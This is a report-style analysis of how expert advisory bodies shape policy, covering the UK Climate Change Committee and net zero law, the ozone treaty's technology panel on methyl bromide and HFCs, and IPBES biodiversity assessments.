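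Although the US government has left, 55 scientists at US institutions are authors on the next assessment, and universities and philanthropies have raised money for their travel. As things stand, American research will help shape the chapters, but the US government will have no part in approving the summaries. Its absence means one fewer government can object to the wording. It also means that a future administration could dismiss the summaries because the United States never agreed to them.

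## From a global climate finding to a British law

The IPCC released its special report on 1.5°C on 8 October 2018. On 27 June 2019, Britain adopted a new legal target to cut its net greenhouse gas emissions to at least 100% below their 1990 level by 2050. A national body, the Climate Change Committee, had worked out what the IPCC's global finding meant for Britain and advised ministers to adopt the target and its date. The IPCC itself had not advised any country to adopt such a target.

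### Nine months from report to law

Parliament created the Committee in the Climate Change Act 2008, which also contained the old target, a cut of 80% by 2050. The Act allows ministers to change the target only after significant developments in climate science or in European or international law or policy. They must ask for the Committee's advice first, and must publish their reasons if they depart from it. The Paris Agreement and the special report gave ministers grounds to reopen the target, and they moved quickly:

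- **15 October 2018.** The UK, Scottish and Welsh governments asked the Committee when Britain should reach net zero and what it would cost. They told it to leave alone the interim limits already in law.
- **2 May 2019.** The Committee published its report, *Net Zero*, and recommended 2050.
- **12 June 2019.** Theresa May's government put a draft order before Parliament. Its main effect was to replace "80%" with "100%" in the first section of the Act.
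- **24 June 2019.** The House of Commons approved the order without a vote, after a debate of about 90 minutes.
- **27 June 2019.** The order took effect.

The government had been moving towards a net zero law for some time before the IPCC published its special report. In March 2016 a minister told the Commons that the question was how to put net zero into law, not whether to. That October the Committee advised waiting, because it thought the evidence was too thin to choose a date. In April 2018, six months before the special report, the energy minister Claire Perry announced that the government would ask the Committee for new advice once the report was out. The report gave the Committee the evidence it needed to provide that advice.

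Politics also affected the timing. By the spring of 2019, school strikes and street protests had made climate change a higher political priority, and May had announced her resignation. In Carbon Brief's *What the Climate Change Act does* (2025), Jill Rutter of the Institute for Government, a think tank, describes the new target as part of May's legacy. A prime minister with more time in office might have taken longer to decide.

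### What the Committee added

The special report's date of around 2050 was for global net-zero emissions of carbon dioxide alone. In the same pathways, emissions of all greenhouse gases together reach net zero later, around 2070, because methane from farming is hard to eliminate. The IPCC could not say which countries should cut emissions faster than the global average, since its member governments disagree about that.

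The Committee was advising only Britain, so it could recommend that the country reach net zero for all greenhouse gases by 2050, about twenty years ahead of the global pathway. Its argument was partly ethical, because Britain is rich and has emitted a great deal since the industrial revolution. The Committee also did not think it could credibly promise an earlier date for the whole country. It recommended 2045 for Scotland, which has more room for trees and for storing carbon dioxide, and only a 95% cut by 2050 for Wales, which has a lot of livestock.

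To show the target was feasible, the Committee sorted possible measures into three groups. "Core" measures were cheap enough to make sense even under the old 80% target. "Further ambition" measures were harder or more expensive, and adding them brought the total cut to 96%. The last 4% would have to come from options the Committee called speculative, such as larger changes in diet or more removal of carbon dioxide from the air.

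These scenarios described changes in particular industries. Electricity supply would roughly double as cars and heating switched to electricity. Sales of new petrol and diesel cars would end by 2035 at the latest, and people would eat about 20% less beef, lamb and dairy. This detail would be much more useful to a transport minister than the IPCC's global bars for electric cars, but it did not settle which taxes or rules would bring about the changes.

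The Committee estimated the annual cost at 1 to 2% of GDP in 2050. It said that in 2008 Parliament had accepted a cost in that range for the 80% target, and that the same money would now achieve a larger cut in emissions because technology had become cheaper. The chancellor, Philip Hammond, warned in a letter to May that reached the press that net zero would cost more than £1 trillion. The two estimates are roughly consistent. A cost of £35 billion a year would be about 1.6% of Britain's GDP at the time, which was about £2.2 trillion, and would total just over £1 trillion over thirty years.

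The Committee's choice of a single date probably did more than any of its scenarios to get the target into law so quickly. If it had set out the consequences of 2045, 2050 and 2060 without recommending one, May would have had to pick a date and defend it against the Treasury on her own. With a recommendation, she could point to independent experts who had already made the choice. Here a national body turned global evidence into a decision by making a recommendation, but this does not prove that a list of options would have failed, because nobody tried one.

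The Committee wanted Britain to meet the target without paying for emission cuts abroad, but May's government kept the right to buy foreign carbon credits. The Committee also wanted the law to cover international flights and shipping. The government left them out of the formal accounts, and regulations to include them did not reach Parliament until 2026.

### How the Act makes ministers answer

The idea for the Act came from a bill that two campaigners at the environmental group Friends of the Earth drafted in 2005. David Cameron, then the Conservative leader of the opposition, took it up the following year. He wanted an independent commission with the power to adjust the targets. The Labour government refused, according to Carbon Brief, and kept the decisions with ministers. The Commons passed the bill by 463 votes to 5.

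The UK and devolved governments jointly appoint the Committee's chair and its five to eight other members. Under the Act, they must look for expertise in fields such as climate science, economics, energy supply and business competitiveness. They can give the Committee general directions but cannot tell it what to put in its advice.

Much of its work concerns carbon budgets, which are legal limits on the country's total emissions over five years. The government must set each one twelve years before it begins. The limit for 2038 to 2042 is 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, an average of 107 million a year. If a cold winter raised one year's emissions to 115 million, the country could still comply by averaging 105 million over the other four.

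The Act then creates two duties to respond. When ministers set a budget, they must take the Committee's advice into account and publish their reasons if they choose a different level. The Committee also reports to Parliament every June on whether emissions are falling fast enough, usually with a long list of recommendations. The government must reply to that report by 15 October, but it doesn't have to agree with it.

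Neither duty requires ministers to follow the advice, but both make it harder to ignore quietly. They also create a public record of the advice and the replies, which makes its uptake easier to trace than that of most of the IPCC's work.

### Targets accepted, delivery behind

The government's guidance page *Carbon Budgets* (2026) gives the level of all seven budgets and the results so far:

| Budget | Years | Limit (million tonnes) | Result |
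|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2008–12 | 3,018 | Met, with 1% to spare |
| Second | 2013–17 | 2,782 | Met, with 14% to spare |
| Third | 2018–22 | 2,544 | Met, with 15% to spare |
| Fourth | 2023–27 | 1,950 | In progress |
| Fifth | 2028–32 | 1,725 | Not started |
| Sixth | 2033–37 | 965 | Not started |
| Seventh | 2038–42 | 535 | Not started |

The steep drop between the fifth and sixth budgets comes from the 2019 change, since the first five were based on the old 80% target. The sixth and seventh also count international flights and shipping, so the drop is larger than it looks.

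According to Carbon Brief, no government, whether Labour, coalition or Conservative, has ever set a carbon budget against the Committee's advice, even though that advice is not binding. The margins in the table are weaker evidence of what policy achieved, because the recession after 2008 and the pandemic both cut emissions independently of climate policy.

The Committee's progress reports are much less favourable. In 2022 it judged that credible policies covered only 39% of the emission cuts needed for the sixth budget. In 2024 it found credible plans for about a third of the cuts needed to meet Britain's international pledge for 2030. Both figures are low, but they refer to different targets, so they do not show a decline. The Committee's June 2026 report again found the government too slow, according to the Environmental Audit Committee's *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026),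 a notice of a parliamentary hearing.

Governments have been more willing to accept the carbon budgets the Committee recommends than the measures it proposes for meeting them. A budget that starts in twelve years mostly constrains later governments, while advice to limit flights or eat less meat annoys voters now. Ministers have often ignored the Committee's advice on airport expansion and diets.

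The courts have closed part of this gap. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's net-zero strategy was unlawful. Officials had calculated that the policies they could quantify would deliver about 95% of the cuts needed for the sixth carbon budget. But they had not told the minister how much each policy would contribute, and the published strategy left out the shortfall. The government wrote a new plan in March 2023. In May 2024 the High Court ruled against that plan too, because the minister had assumed, without enough information about the risks, that every policy would work in full.

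Environmental groups brought these cases, and the Committee was not a party to them. Its work mattered mainly because the sixth budget, which followed its advice, gave the judges a figure to test the government's plans against. The court required ministers to do their calculations properly and publish them, but it did not order any particular policy. Ministers produced a third plan in October 2025.

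### The seventh budget

In February 2025 the Committee advised the government to cut emissions to 87% below 1990 levels by 2040. In their impact assessment, ministers also considered cuts of 83% and 89%. They rejected 83% because investors might hold back, and 89% because the country might fail to deliver it. In June 2026 the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, proposed the Committee's 87% target.

The government disagreed with much of the analysis behind that number. The Committee put the net cost of reaching net zero at about 0.2% of GDP, far below its own 2019 estimate. The government's figure for the seventh budget was 1.2%, with a range of 0.8 to 1.6%. The government expected technology prices to fall more slowly. It also relied less on changes in diet and flying, so it needed more of the expensive machinery that removes carbon dioxide from the air.

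The sixfold difference in cost did not lead to a different target. The government calculated that the budget would still bring net benefits of £865 billion by 2050, compared with abandoning net zero. That total includes £1,495 billion for avoided climate damage, without which the budget would have a net cost of £630 billion. The case for the target therefore depends heavily on how much the government thinks avoided emissions are worth.

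The Commons approved the budget on 24 June 2026 by a majority of more than 230. All 85 Conservatives and all six members of the right-wing party Reform UK who took part voted against it, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). A day earlier, the House of Lords had voted 61 to 60 for an amendment that expressed regret about the order but did not block it, according to UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026). Lord Deben, who had chaired the Committee for more than a decade, was the only Conservative to vote against the amendment.

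### Who decides?

In the Commons debate, Claire Coutinho, the Conservatives' energy spokesperson, criticised the Committee at length, calling it an "unelected advisory body" whose assumptions determine how the country spends billions of pounds (Hansard, 2026). Her main example was offshore wind. The Committee had assumed a cost of £38 per megawatt-hour, while the government was signing contracts at £82 and later raised its own estimate above £100. She asked why anyone should trust the rest of the Committee's assumptions if it was so wrong about a well-understood technology.

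Toby Perkins, the Labour chair of the Environmental Audit Committee, replied that a carbon budget sets only the target. Ministers decide how to meet it in a later delivery plan, and can reject the Committee's suggestions. The Energy and Climate Intelligence Unit, a non-profit that supports climate action, adds in its *Analysis* that the government can set a higher or lower budget and that both Houses must approve it.

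These replies are right about the law but understate how hard it is to depart from the Committee's advice in practice. MPs cannot amend an order of this kind, so they could only accept or reject 87%. The 83% and 89% alternatives appeared only in the impact assessment. A minister who wanted 83% would have had to publish reasons and prepare for a lawsuit. Following the Committee is nearly always easier, which probably helps explain why ministers have done so for seven budgets in a row. The dispute over wind costs matters because an error in the Committee's assumptions can pass straight into law if ministers almost never depart from its recommendation.

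Parliament deserves some of the blame, though. It approved the 2019 target without a vote and the sixth budget in 17 minutes, in a small committee. It debated the seventh for three hours. The Climate Change Committee could also help by publishing two or three possible budgets with the consequences of each, alongside the one it prefers, so that MPs could debate the options as well as whether to trust its advice.

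Kemi Badenoch, the Conservative leader, promised in October 2025 to repeal the Act and did not propose a replacement. Only about 18 months earlier, Coutinho had defended the legal carbon budgets as energy secretary. Reform UK has promised to drop net zero. In May 2026, by contrast, a group called Carbon Reckoning wrote to Miliband that a cut of 87% was too small to meet Britain's international obligations, and began raising money for a court case.

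The Conservative MP Andrew Bowie had a motion to repeal the Climate Change Act on the Commons timetable for 2 September 2026, and UK Parliament's *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill* (2026) lists a private member's bill with the same aim. Such bills seldom pass without government support, and Labour has a large majority. But the Act has no special protection, so after the next general election, due by August 2029, an ordinary majority in Parliament could abolish the target, the Committee and the government's duty to respond to the Committee.

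## Technical options on request under the ozone treaty

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, governments ask their expert advisers much narrower questions than the IPCC or the Climate Change Committee receive. For example, they asked how many tonnes of a pesticide American tomato growers would need two years later. The experts recommended one figure, governments agreed on a different one, and a US agency then wrote its own limit into a rule. Because each step produced a number, it is unusually easy to compare the advice with the decisions that followed.

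The treaty's member governments, called parties, have three assessment panels. The Scientific Assessment Panel studies the atmosphere and the recovery of the ozone layer. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel studies the harm that extra ultraviolet radiation does to people and ecosystems. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) studies what can replace the chemicals the treaty controls, how well the replacements work and what they cost.

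### How TEAP works

The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXIV/8* contains TEAP's current terms of reference, which date from 2012. TEAP supplies technical information, "and recommendations when specifically requested", but it "does not evaluate policy issues and does not recommend policy". It may not judge the merit or success of national plans and regulations. The parties wrote into these terms the restraint that Tol accuses the IPCC of practising informally.

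Because TEAP is allowed to make technical recommendations, it can tell the parties that a country needs 444 tonnes of a chemical next year, which is far more specific than a list of options. Governments can treat that figure as technical advice because they have already agreed in a treaty to stop using the chemical. They disagree mostly about how fast they can do it.

TEAP has about 20 members, and each of its technical options committees has about 20. The committees cover particular uses, such as refrigeration, foams and fire suppression. Governments nominate TEAP's members, and the annual Meeting of the Parties appoints them for up to four years at a time. The chairs of each committee choose its other members in consultation with TEAP. About half the experts should come from developing countries. Current government representatives cannot serve on TEAP, and members must not take instructions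 from governments, companies or campaign groups.

TEAP's members write its reports by consensus and must record minority views. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, but not TEAP's reports. TEAP forwards a committee's report to the parties with any comments of its own, but it can correct only factual and editorial errors, and only if the committee's chairs agree.

A request usually starts with a formal decision at the parties' annual meeting. TEAP then assigns the work to a committee or sets up a task force, which normally lasts no more than a year. Government delegates question the experts at a mid-year working group, and often ask for more analysis before the parties decide at their next annual meeting. For example, the task force listed on the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's page *TEAP Replenishment Task Force (Decision XXXVII/6) Members* had to estimate how much money the treaty's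 fund for developing countries would need from 2027 to 2029. According to IISD, delegates gave TEAP further guidance in July 2026 for a supplementary report to inform negotiations in November. The parties can therefore correct a badly framed question within months, while an IPCC assessment takes years.

### How much methyl bromide is critical?

Methyl bromide is a gas that growers inject into soil to kill pests and fungi before planting crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. It also damages the ozone layer. In 1997 the parties agreed that developed countries would stop producing and importing it by 2005, except for "critical" uses. A use is critical if losing methyl bromide would significantly disrupt the market and no technically and economically feasible alternative exists.

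Each year, governments nominate critical uses and state how much they want. TEAP's methyl bromide committee checks the nominations and often recommends less. For instance, Australia asked for 6.2 tonnes for flower growers to use in 2007, and the committee recommended 3.6 tonnes, according to TEAP's *Evaluations of 2006 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Matters* (2006). The committee recommended less because Australian research had shown that 35 grams per square metre was enough under plastic film that lets little gas escape. If a government supplies too little information, the committee's working rules, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, require it to mark the nomination "unable to assess" and explain what is missing.

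Governments could not agree on the first exemptions in November 2003, but they met again in March 2004 and reached a compromise that capped total use and new production separately. They also set up a group to review the committee's procedures, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2004), which reports on UN talks.

The 2006 round shows how far governments were willing to depart from the advice. The decisions in this table come from the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XVIII/13*, and all amounts are in tonnes:

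| Party and year of use | Requested | Committee's advice | Parties' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2008 | 6,415 | 4,339 | 5,356 |
| Japan, 2008 | 590 | 444 | 444 |
| European Community, 2007 | 1,240 | 689 | 689 |
| Israel, 2007 | 1,237 | 933 | 967 |
| New Zealand, 2007 | 33 | 6 | 18 |

The committee wanted to cut the American request by 2,076 tonnes, and the parties restored 1,017 tonnes of that, just under half. Japan and the European Community received the amounts the committee had advised.

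The main dispute was about how quickly American growers could switch from methyl bromide. For tomatoes, peppers, aubergines and strawberries in the southeast, the committee assumed a transition rate of 25% in 2008, citing experience in Spain, Italy and Australia. Four of the 31 members present dissented, arguing that the committee should accept the US government's timetable unless it had strong evidence against it. They also pointed out that growers in some other countries had switched partly because regulators had restricted the supply.

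The objection was reasonable because how fast growers can switch depends partly on how strictly their government regulates them. An apparently technical estimate therefore contained an assumption about policy. But the dissenters' solution would have left the committee with little to check. If the committee had to accept each government's timetable, a government could get a larger exemption by planning a slower transition.

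The argument continued when the parties met in New Delhi that autumn. The United States said that the committee had exceeded its mandate by substituting its judgement for governments', according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 30 October* (2006). Chile wanted to adopt the recommendations unchanged, and Switzerland called accepting them a matter of principle. The United States, Australia, Israel and New Zealand challenged particular figures, and each received more than the committee had advised for some uses. The reasons included technical errors, new information and bargaining, so not every departure from the committee's advice was a political defeat for the experts.

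Stockpiles were potentially a bigger issue. American companies held 9,974 tonnes of methyl bromide at the end of 2005, more than one and a half times what the United States requested for 2008. The committee did not reduce its recommendations to account for these stocks and left the matter to the parties. The European Community proposed limiting stocks to less than 25% of the exempted quantity. The parties rejected any cap but asked TEAP to publish each country's reported stocks every year.

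### From the parties' decision to an American rule

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) turned the parties' decisions into national rules. In *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone*, the rule for 2008, the agency states that it is acting to reflect what the parties had agreed. It authorised 4,813.5 tonnes of methyl bromide, according to *EPA authorizes critical uses of methyl bromide for 2008*, an article in the pest control magazine PCT. That was less than the parties had allowed but 474 tonnes more than the committee had advised.

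For 2008, the EPA allowed only 3,083.8 tonnes to come from new production or imports, and the rest had to come from stocks, as AgroPages' *US finalises fumigant figures* (2008) reported. That limit was about a third lower than the 4,595 tonnes of new supply the parties had allowed. For 2007, the United States had asked for 29% of its 1991 baseline and the parties had allowed 26.4%, but the EPA had also authorised less, at 24.4%, according to SeedQuest (2006).

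The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had challenged the 2005 exemptions in court, arguing that the EPA had ignored the parties' conditions, including one on using existing stocks. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the parties' decisions are not "law" under the Clean Air Act and that American courts cannot enforce them. Treating the decisions as law, the judges said, might mean that Congress had unconstitutionally given lawmaking power to an international body. The committee's advice could therefore gain legal force in the United States only if the parties accepted it and the EPA then put it in a rule.

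Governments requested 18,700 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2005 but only 2.85 tonnes for 2025, all of it for a strawberry nursery in Canada, according to TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024). These figures exclude quarantine treatments, which are exempt, and undeclared stocks that the committee thinks may total about 1,000 tonnes.

It is hard to say how much of this decline the committee caused. American requests fell from 39% of the baseline in 2005 to 2.5% in 2013, while authorised amounts fell from 37% to 2.2%, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* page. So most of the decline came from smaller requests rather than from cuts to what was requested. Governments may have asked for less because they expected the committee to object, but growers were also adopting alternatives.

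### Substitutes for HFCs

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced many ozone-depleting chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners. They do not damage the ozone layer, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2009, the United States, Canada, Mexico and several island states began proposing to reduce HFCs under the ozone treaty. Other governments, including India and the Gulf states, doubted that affordable substitutes would work well enough, especially in hot climates.

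The parties responded by asking TEAP for a series of reports on alternatives. A TEAP task force published one of these, *Further Information on Alternatives to Ozone-Depleting Substances*, in March 2016, seven months before the final negotiations in Kigali, Rwanda. The task force had to compare substances on several criteria, including climate impact, safety, efficiency, cost and performance at high temperatures.

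No substance was best on every criterion. In air conditioners, for example, the common refrigerant R-410A warms the climate about 2,088 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide over a century, compared with 675 times for R-32 and about 3 times for propane. But R-32 is mildly flammable and propane is highly flammable, so a government that wants the lowest emissions has to consider building codes and technician training.

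The task force also modelled different switching dates for developing countries. If manufacturers began converting all new refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment in 2020, annual demand for refrigerants would peak at the equivalent of about 820 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The peak would be about 1,025 million tonnes if they delayed fixed air conditioners until 2025, and about 1,330 million tonnes, 62% higher than in the first case, if they delayed everything until then. These scenarios were policy options in the full sense because the task force did not recommend a date. Negotiators could see how a five-year delay would affect emissions and decide whether the extra time was worth it.

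In October 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment. Developed countries agreed to cut HFCs by 85% by 2036, with most starting in 2019. Most developing countries agreed to freeze HFC use in 2024 and cut it by 80% by 2045. India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the Gulf states got until 2028 for the freeze and 2047 for an 85% cut. The parties also created an exemption for 34 countries with very hot climates, and asked TEAP to review alternatives to HFCs in 2022 and every five years after that.

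The dates do not match the task force's scenarios, and governments settled them by bargaining. The exemption for hot countries is better evidence of TEAP's influence, because the parties had repeatedly asked it how substitutes performed at high temperatures. But those countries would probably have demanded special treatment even without a report. The most plausible effect of TEAP's work is that governments could no longer claim that no substitutes existed, and had to argue about particular uses and climates.

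Some domestic rules followed the amendment, but others came before the 2016 reports and could not have drawn on them. The European Union passed a law in 2014 to cut HFC sales by 79% by 2030. The law also banned some small air conditioners from 2025 if their refrigerant had a warming effect of 750 or more on the scale above. The US Congress adopted the Kigali timetable in a 2020 law, and in 2023 the EPA set a limit of 700 for new home air conditioners, just high enough to allow R-32.

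By late 2024, 154 of the 160 parties that had ratified the amendment had licensing systems for HFCs, according to a Taiwanese official's report on that year's meeting (盧, 2025, *出席「蒙特婁議定書第三十六次締約方會議」報告*). The amendment requires these systems, so they are evidence of the treaty's effect rather than the panel's. Centro Galileo's *Business Opportunities from European Union and United States Regulations Requiring Climate-Friendly Refrigerants* says that TEAP and its committees guide the choice of replacement technology. That is plausible for engineers and ministries without their own laboratories, but the panel's guidance is hard to trace in legislation.

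### Would the treaty have worked without TEAP?

Several features of the ozone problem made it easier to solve, regardless of what the experts wrote. One was the small number of producers. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals, in the mid-1980s, and in 1988 it promised to stop. The methyl bromide industry was also concentrated. Wiley Rein & Fielding (2006), the law firm that represented an industry group in the American court case, said the group's members produced and imported all of the country's supply. For 2008, the EPA divided the entire allowance for new production among four companies, and Chemtura got about 61%.

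Money and trade rules also mattered. In 1990 the parties created a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of complying, and donors pledged $2.1 billion to it between 1991 and 2005. The treaty also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined, so staying out could mean losing suppliers and customers. But India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, told the 2006 meeting that one lesson of the Protocol was that trade restrictions were inadvisable.

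At the same meeting, the parties raised TEAP's figures for methyl bromide but approved its recommendations on CFCs for asthma inhalers unchanged. Those recommendations were 535 tonnes for the European Community for 2007 and 385 tonnes for the United States for 2008. The inhaler exemptions involved a small number of drug companies that were already developing alternatives, while the methyl bromide exemptions affected many growers and crops. TEAP had the same authority in both cases, so the different outcomes probably came from the politics and the available substitutes.

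But TEAP's work can also affect which substitutes are available. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), the policy scholar Edward Parson credits much of the treaty's success to the technology panels. Engineers from competing companies met on the committees, worked out which replacements were practical and took that knowledge back to their employers. In 1989 TEAP's forerunner reported that countries could phase out nearly all CFCs by 2000. In 1990 the parties replaced their original target of a 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000.

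The timing supports Parson's account, although DuPont's promise came before the 1989 report. Governments also signed the original treaty before the panels existed, so TEAP cannot be the reason they began to cooperate. It more likely helped them go faster once they had agreed on the goal. The fund and the trade rules gave countries reasons to use the advice, and TEAP helped work out how much money the fund needed.

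Comparisons with AI have mostly focused on the treaty's scientific side. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues named the Scientific Assessment Panel as one model for an expert commission on AI. They warned that rapid progress makes future AI capabilities and their effects hard to predict. This would be a particular problem for an AI panel modelled on TEAP, because TEAP can usually compare existing chemicals using measured properties and known prices.

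### Experts from industry

People who make or use a chemical often know the most about replacing it. The methyl bromide committee found little published research on alternatives for treating mills and stored food. Most of the evidence came from commercial trials, so the committee had to ask companies to release their results. A panel that excluded everyone with industry ties would have struggled to judge whether a mill could switch, and might have accepted a government's claims because it could not check them.

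TEAP has therefore always included people from industry. José Pons, one of its three co-chairs in 2006, came from a Venezuelan aerosol company. In its latest progress report, TEAP (2026) still issues its disclaimer on behalf of its members and the companies and organisations that employ them.

Greenpeace told the 2006 meeting that multinational chemical companies had too much influence over the treaty, and that this put some alternatives at a disadvantage. It wanted committee members to have no financial ties to the industry. A chemical company can support a rapid phase-out of an old product because it holds patents on the replacement, and its experts may then underrate cheap alternatives such as propane.

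Governments disagreed about how much members should disclose. At the same meeting, some delegates feared that a longer list of interests would exclude many existing TEAP members from parts of the work. This suggests that ties to industry were common, but not that they distorted the advice. The methyl bromide committee recommended against 3,085 tonnes of the exemptions that governments had requested that year, so any industry members trying to protect sales had limited success.

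The clearest sign of partiality in that round was that all four dissenters on the American nominations came from one country, which TEAP did not name. The dissenters asked to remain anonymous. TEAP's co-chairs agreed "with reservation" and asked the parties whether to allow anonymous dissent in future. The dissenters may have known more about local farming, or they may have been defending their government's position, but readers could not judge which without knowing who they were.

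The rules have since become stricter. Every year, members must declare their jobs, shares, patents, research funding and significant advice to governments. A conflict exists if a reasonable person would think that an interest significantly impairs a member's objectivity or gives someone an unfair advantage. Strong opinions do not count as conflicts. Members may keep commercial secrets, but they must say they are withholding something and stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. If a dispute over a TEAP member cannot be resolved, three-quarters of the other members can vote to exclude that person from part of the work.

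The declarations are now public, whereas in 2006 the methyl bromide committee's form was an internal document. They show that experts' knowledge and interests are often hard to separate. On the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *TEAP members* page, co-chair Marta Pizano reports often working as a consultant for the agencies that carry out the treaty's projects. Roberto Peixoto, who co-chairs the refrigeration committee, declares similar work on another of the Secretariat's pages. This work gives them practical experience of what it costs to replace a chemical, but it also means that some of the experts who advise on the treaty earn money from carrying it out.

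Disclosure and recusal work best when an interest belongs to one person and concerns one decision, such as a member's patent on a refrigerant under review. They do much less to counter assumptions that most of a committee shares, because a panel cannot recuse everyone who holds them. It also needs members from outside the industry who know enough to challenge the others. Such people may be scarce where companies hold most of the data, and the UN AI Panel, which includes company employees, faces the same difficulty.

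## Biodiversity and chemicals panels mandated to identify options

The ozone treaty's experts usually answer one technical question at a time, for governments that have already agreed which chemicals to phase out. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), established in 2012, has a much broader mandate. One of its four functions is to support policy by developing tools and methods and helping governments use them. The mandate of a newer panel on chemicals, waste and pollution goes further, because the UN resolution behind it explicitly calls for policy options.

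### How IPBES works

IPBES had 147 member governments at the end of 2024, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–16 December 2024* (2024). The members choose the subjects of assessments, partly from requests by governments and environmental treaty bodies, and approve a scoping report setting out what each assessment will cover. Volunteer experts then write the assessment. Outside experts review the first draft, governments and experts review the second, and governments alone review the last. Delegates then approve the summary line by line, as at the IPCC, which generally requires consensus.

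IPBES's policy-support function is small. A unit at a UN conservation centre in Cambridge arranges online meetings between experts and national officials, works with partners who adapt the findings for particular audiences, and surveys users. A task force of outside experts oversaw work on policy tools until 2023, when governments gave the job to IPBES's two standing committees.

*Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030* (Stott, Tshidada and colleagues, 2025), an external review commissioned by IPBES's members, found that the unit was understaffed. The reviewers also noted that the support staff for each assessment disband six months after governments approve the summary, just when ministries might start to use it.

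### Seventy-one options

In June 2021 governments approved the scope of the "nexus assessment", which examines how biodiversity, water, food and health affect one another and also covers climate change. About 165 experts worked on it for three years.

*Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of the interlinkages among biodiversity* (McElwee, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how five teams of authors, one for each subject, picked what they considered a representative set of 71 "response options". The teams reviewed the evidence on each option against common criteria, including benefits across several subjects, feasibility, effect on equity and contribution to existing global goals. The codes on the paper's chart show that each team contributed between 14 and 16 options, with four options appearing twice. These similar totals suggest that the list reflects a balance among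 the subjects as well as the strength of each option.

Each option was scored from −3 to +3 on several criteria within each of five subjects: biodiversity, water, food, health and climate. The chart shows the average score for each subject as a circle in one of three sizes, blue for benefits and red for harm, and marks where evidence was missing or inconclusive. Most of the circles are blue.

Averaging can hide a negative score. An option that scored +3, +1 and −1 on three criteria for water would average +1 and get the same small blue circle as an option that scored +1 on all three. A minister responsible for a river would want to know about the −1. But the scores for the five subjects were sensibly not added into a total, which would have meant weighing water against health.

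The options also vary widely in kind. They include "dam operation", "reduce pesticide pollution", "universal health coverage" and "reconnecting people with nature". A water agency can change how it runs a dam, while universal health coverage may take a country decades and a large part of its budget. Unlike the IPCC's chart of ways to cut emissions, the chart does not include costs. The key message on the options says only that many are cheap.

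### What governments changed in Windhoek

Governments met in Windhoek, Namibia, in December 2024 to approve the summary. They had already commented on drafts in three rounds, but the negotiations took about twice the 16 hours the organisers had planned.

One of the hardest disputes concerned the effects of food trade on land use, biodiversity and the climate. One delegation called the draft text a red line, arguing that trade also helps to keep people fed and prices stable. Delegates could not agree and deleted the text, as Tsioumanis, Kolinjivadi and colleagues (2024) reported in *IPBES 11 Highlights*. Many delegations supported a new sentence saying that consumption affects distant places through supply chains, but its sponsor withdrew it after others objected. The first objection was reasonable, since many countries depend on imported food, but delegates could have met it by covering both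 the benefits and the harms of trade instead of deleting the text.

Delegates also argued at length about an appendix that briefly describes each of the 71 options. They kept it, with a disclaimer that the plenary had neither negotiated nor approved it. Governments therefore approved the names of the options and the chart of their effects, but not the descriptions. A government can support the option "reform public spending", for example, without having agreed on what it involves.

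Some changes made the summary more accurate. The draft had put the annual shortfall in biodiversity funding at "up to" $1 trillion, and delegates replaced this with a range of $0.3 trillion to $1 trillion. Other wording is harder to defend. Meat was among the most contentious subjects of the week. "Reduce meat overconsumption" is an option on the chart, but the passage on consumption includes it under "sustainable healthy diets", so a reader has to look up the code H06 to find it.

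The Earth Negotiations Bulletin concluded that the experts had protected the summary's scientific integrity, but some participants complained that the text had too many caveats. *Transformative change in a nexus world*, an article about the session, argues that national interests shaped the negotiations more than science did, although it also calls the result ready for governments to use. Both accounts can be right, since IPBES's authors, like the IPCC's, have little power to stop deletions.

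### Pollinators, from assessment to national strategies

An older IPBES assessment, on the much narrower subject of pollinators and food production, is easier to trace into policy. Governments approved it in February 2016. The assessment estimated that 5 to 8% of world crop production, worth $235 billion to $577 billion a year, depends directly on pollination by animals. It also listed possible responses, such as planting flowers around fields and testing pesticides more strictly.

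| Date | What happened | Credit due to the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a decision on pollinators and asked for a new plan of action | Nearly all, since the decision's title refers to the assessment |
| December 2016 | The Netherlands launched a coalition of countries that promised to develop national pollinator strategies | Much, together with Dutch diplomacy |
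| January 2018 | The Netherlands published its own strategy | Some, through the coalition |
| June 2018 | The European Union adopted a pollinators initiative | Some, alongside pressure from within the EU |
| November 2018 | Parties to the Convention adopted a plan of action for 2018 to 2030 | Much, though it updated an initiative that began in 2000 |

The evidence that the assessment influenced policy is weakest for national strategies. Wales had a pollinator plan in 2013, England in 2014, and Ireland and the United States in 2015, so the assessment cannot have caused these plans. Some later countries might have followed their example without it. The EU's 2018 ban on the outdoor use of three neonicotinoid insecticides came from reviews by its own food safety agency. A strategy may also achieve little. In 2020 the European Court of Auditors found that EU measures had not halted the decline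 of wild pollinators.

The assessment had several advantages that the nexus assessment lacks. Its subject was narrow, and the Convention already had a programme on pollinators that needed updating. The coalition also reduced a long report to one request that an environment minister could accept or refuse, which was for each country to write a strategy.

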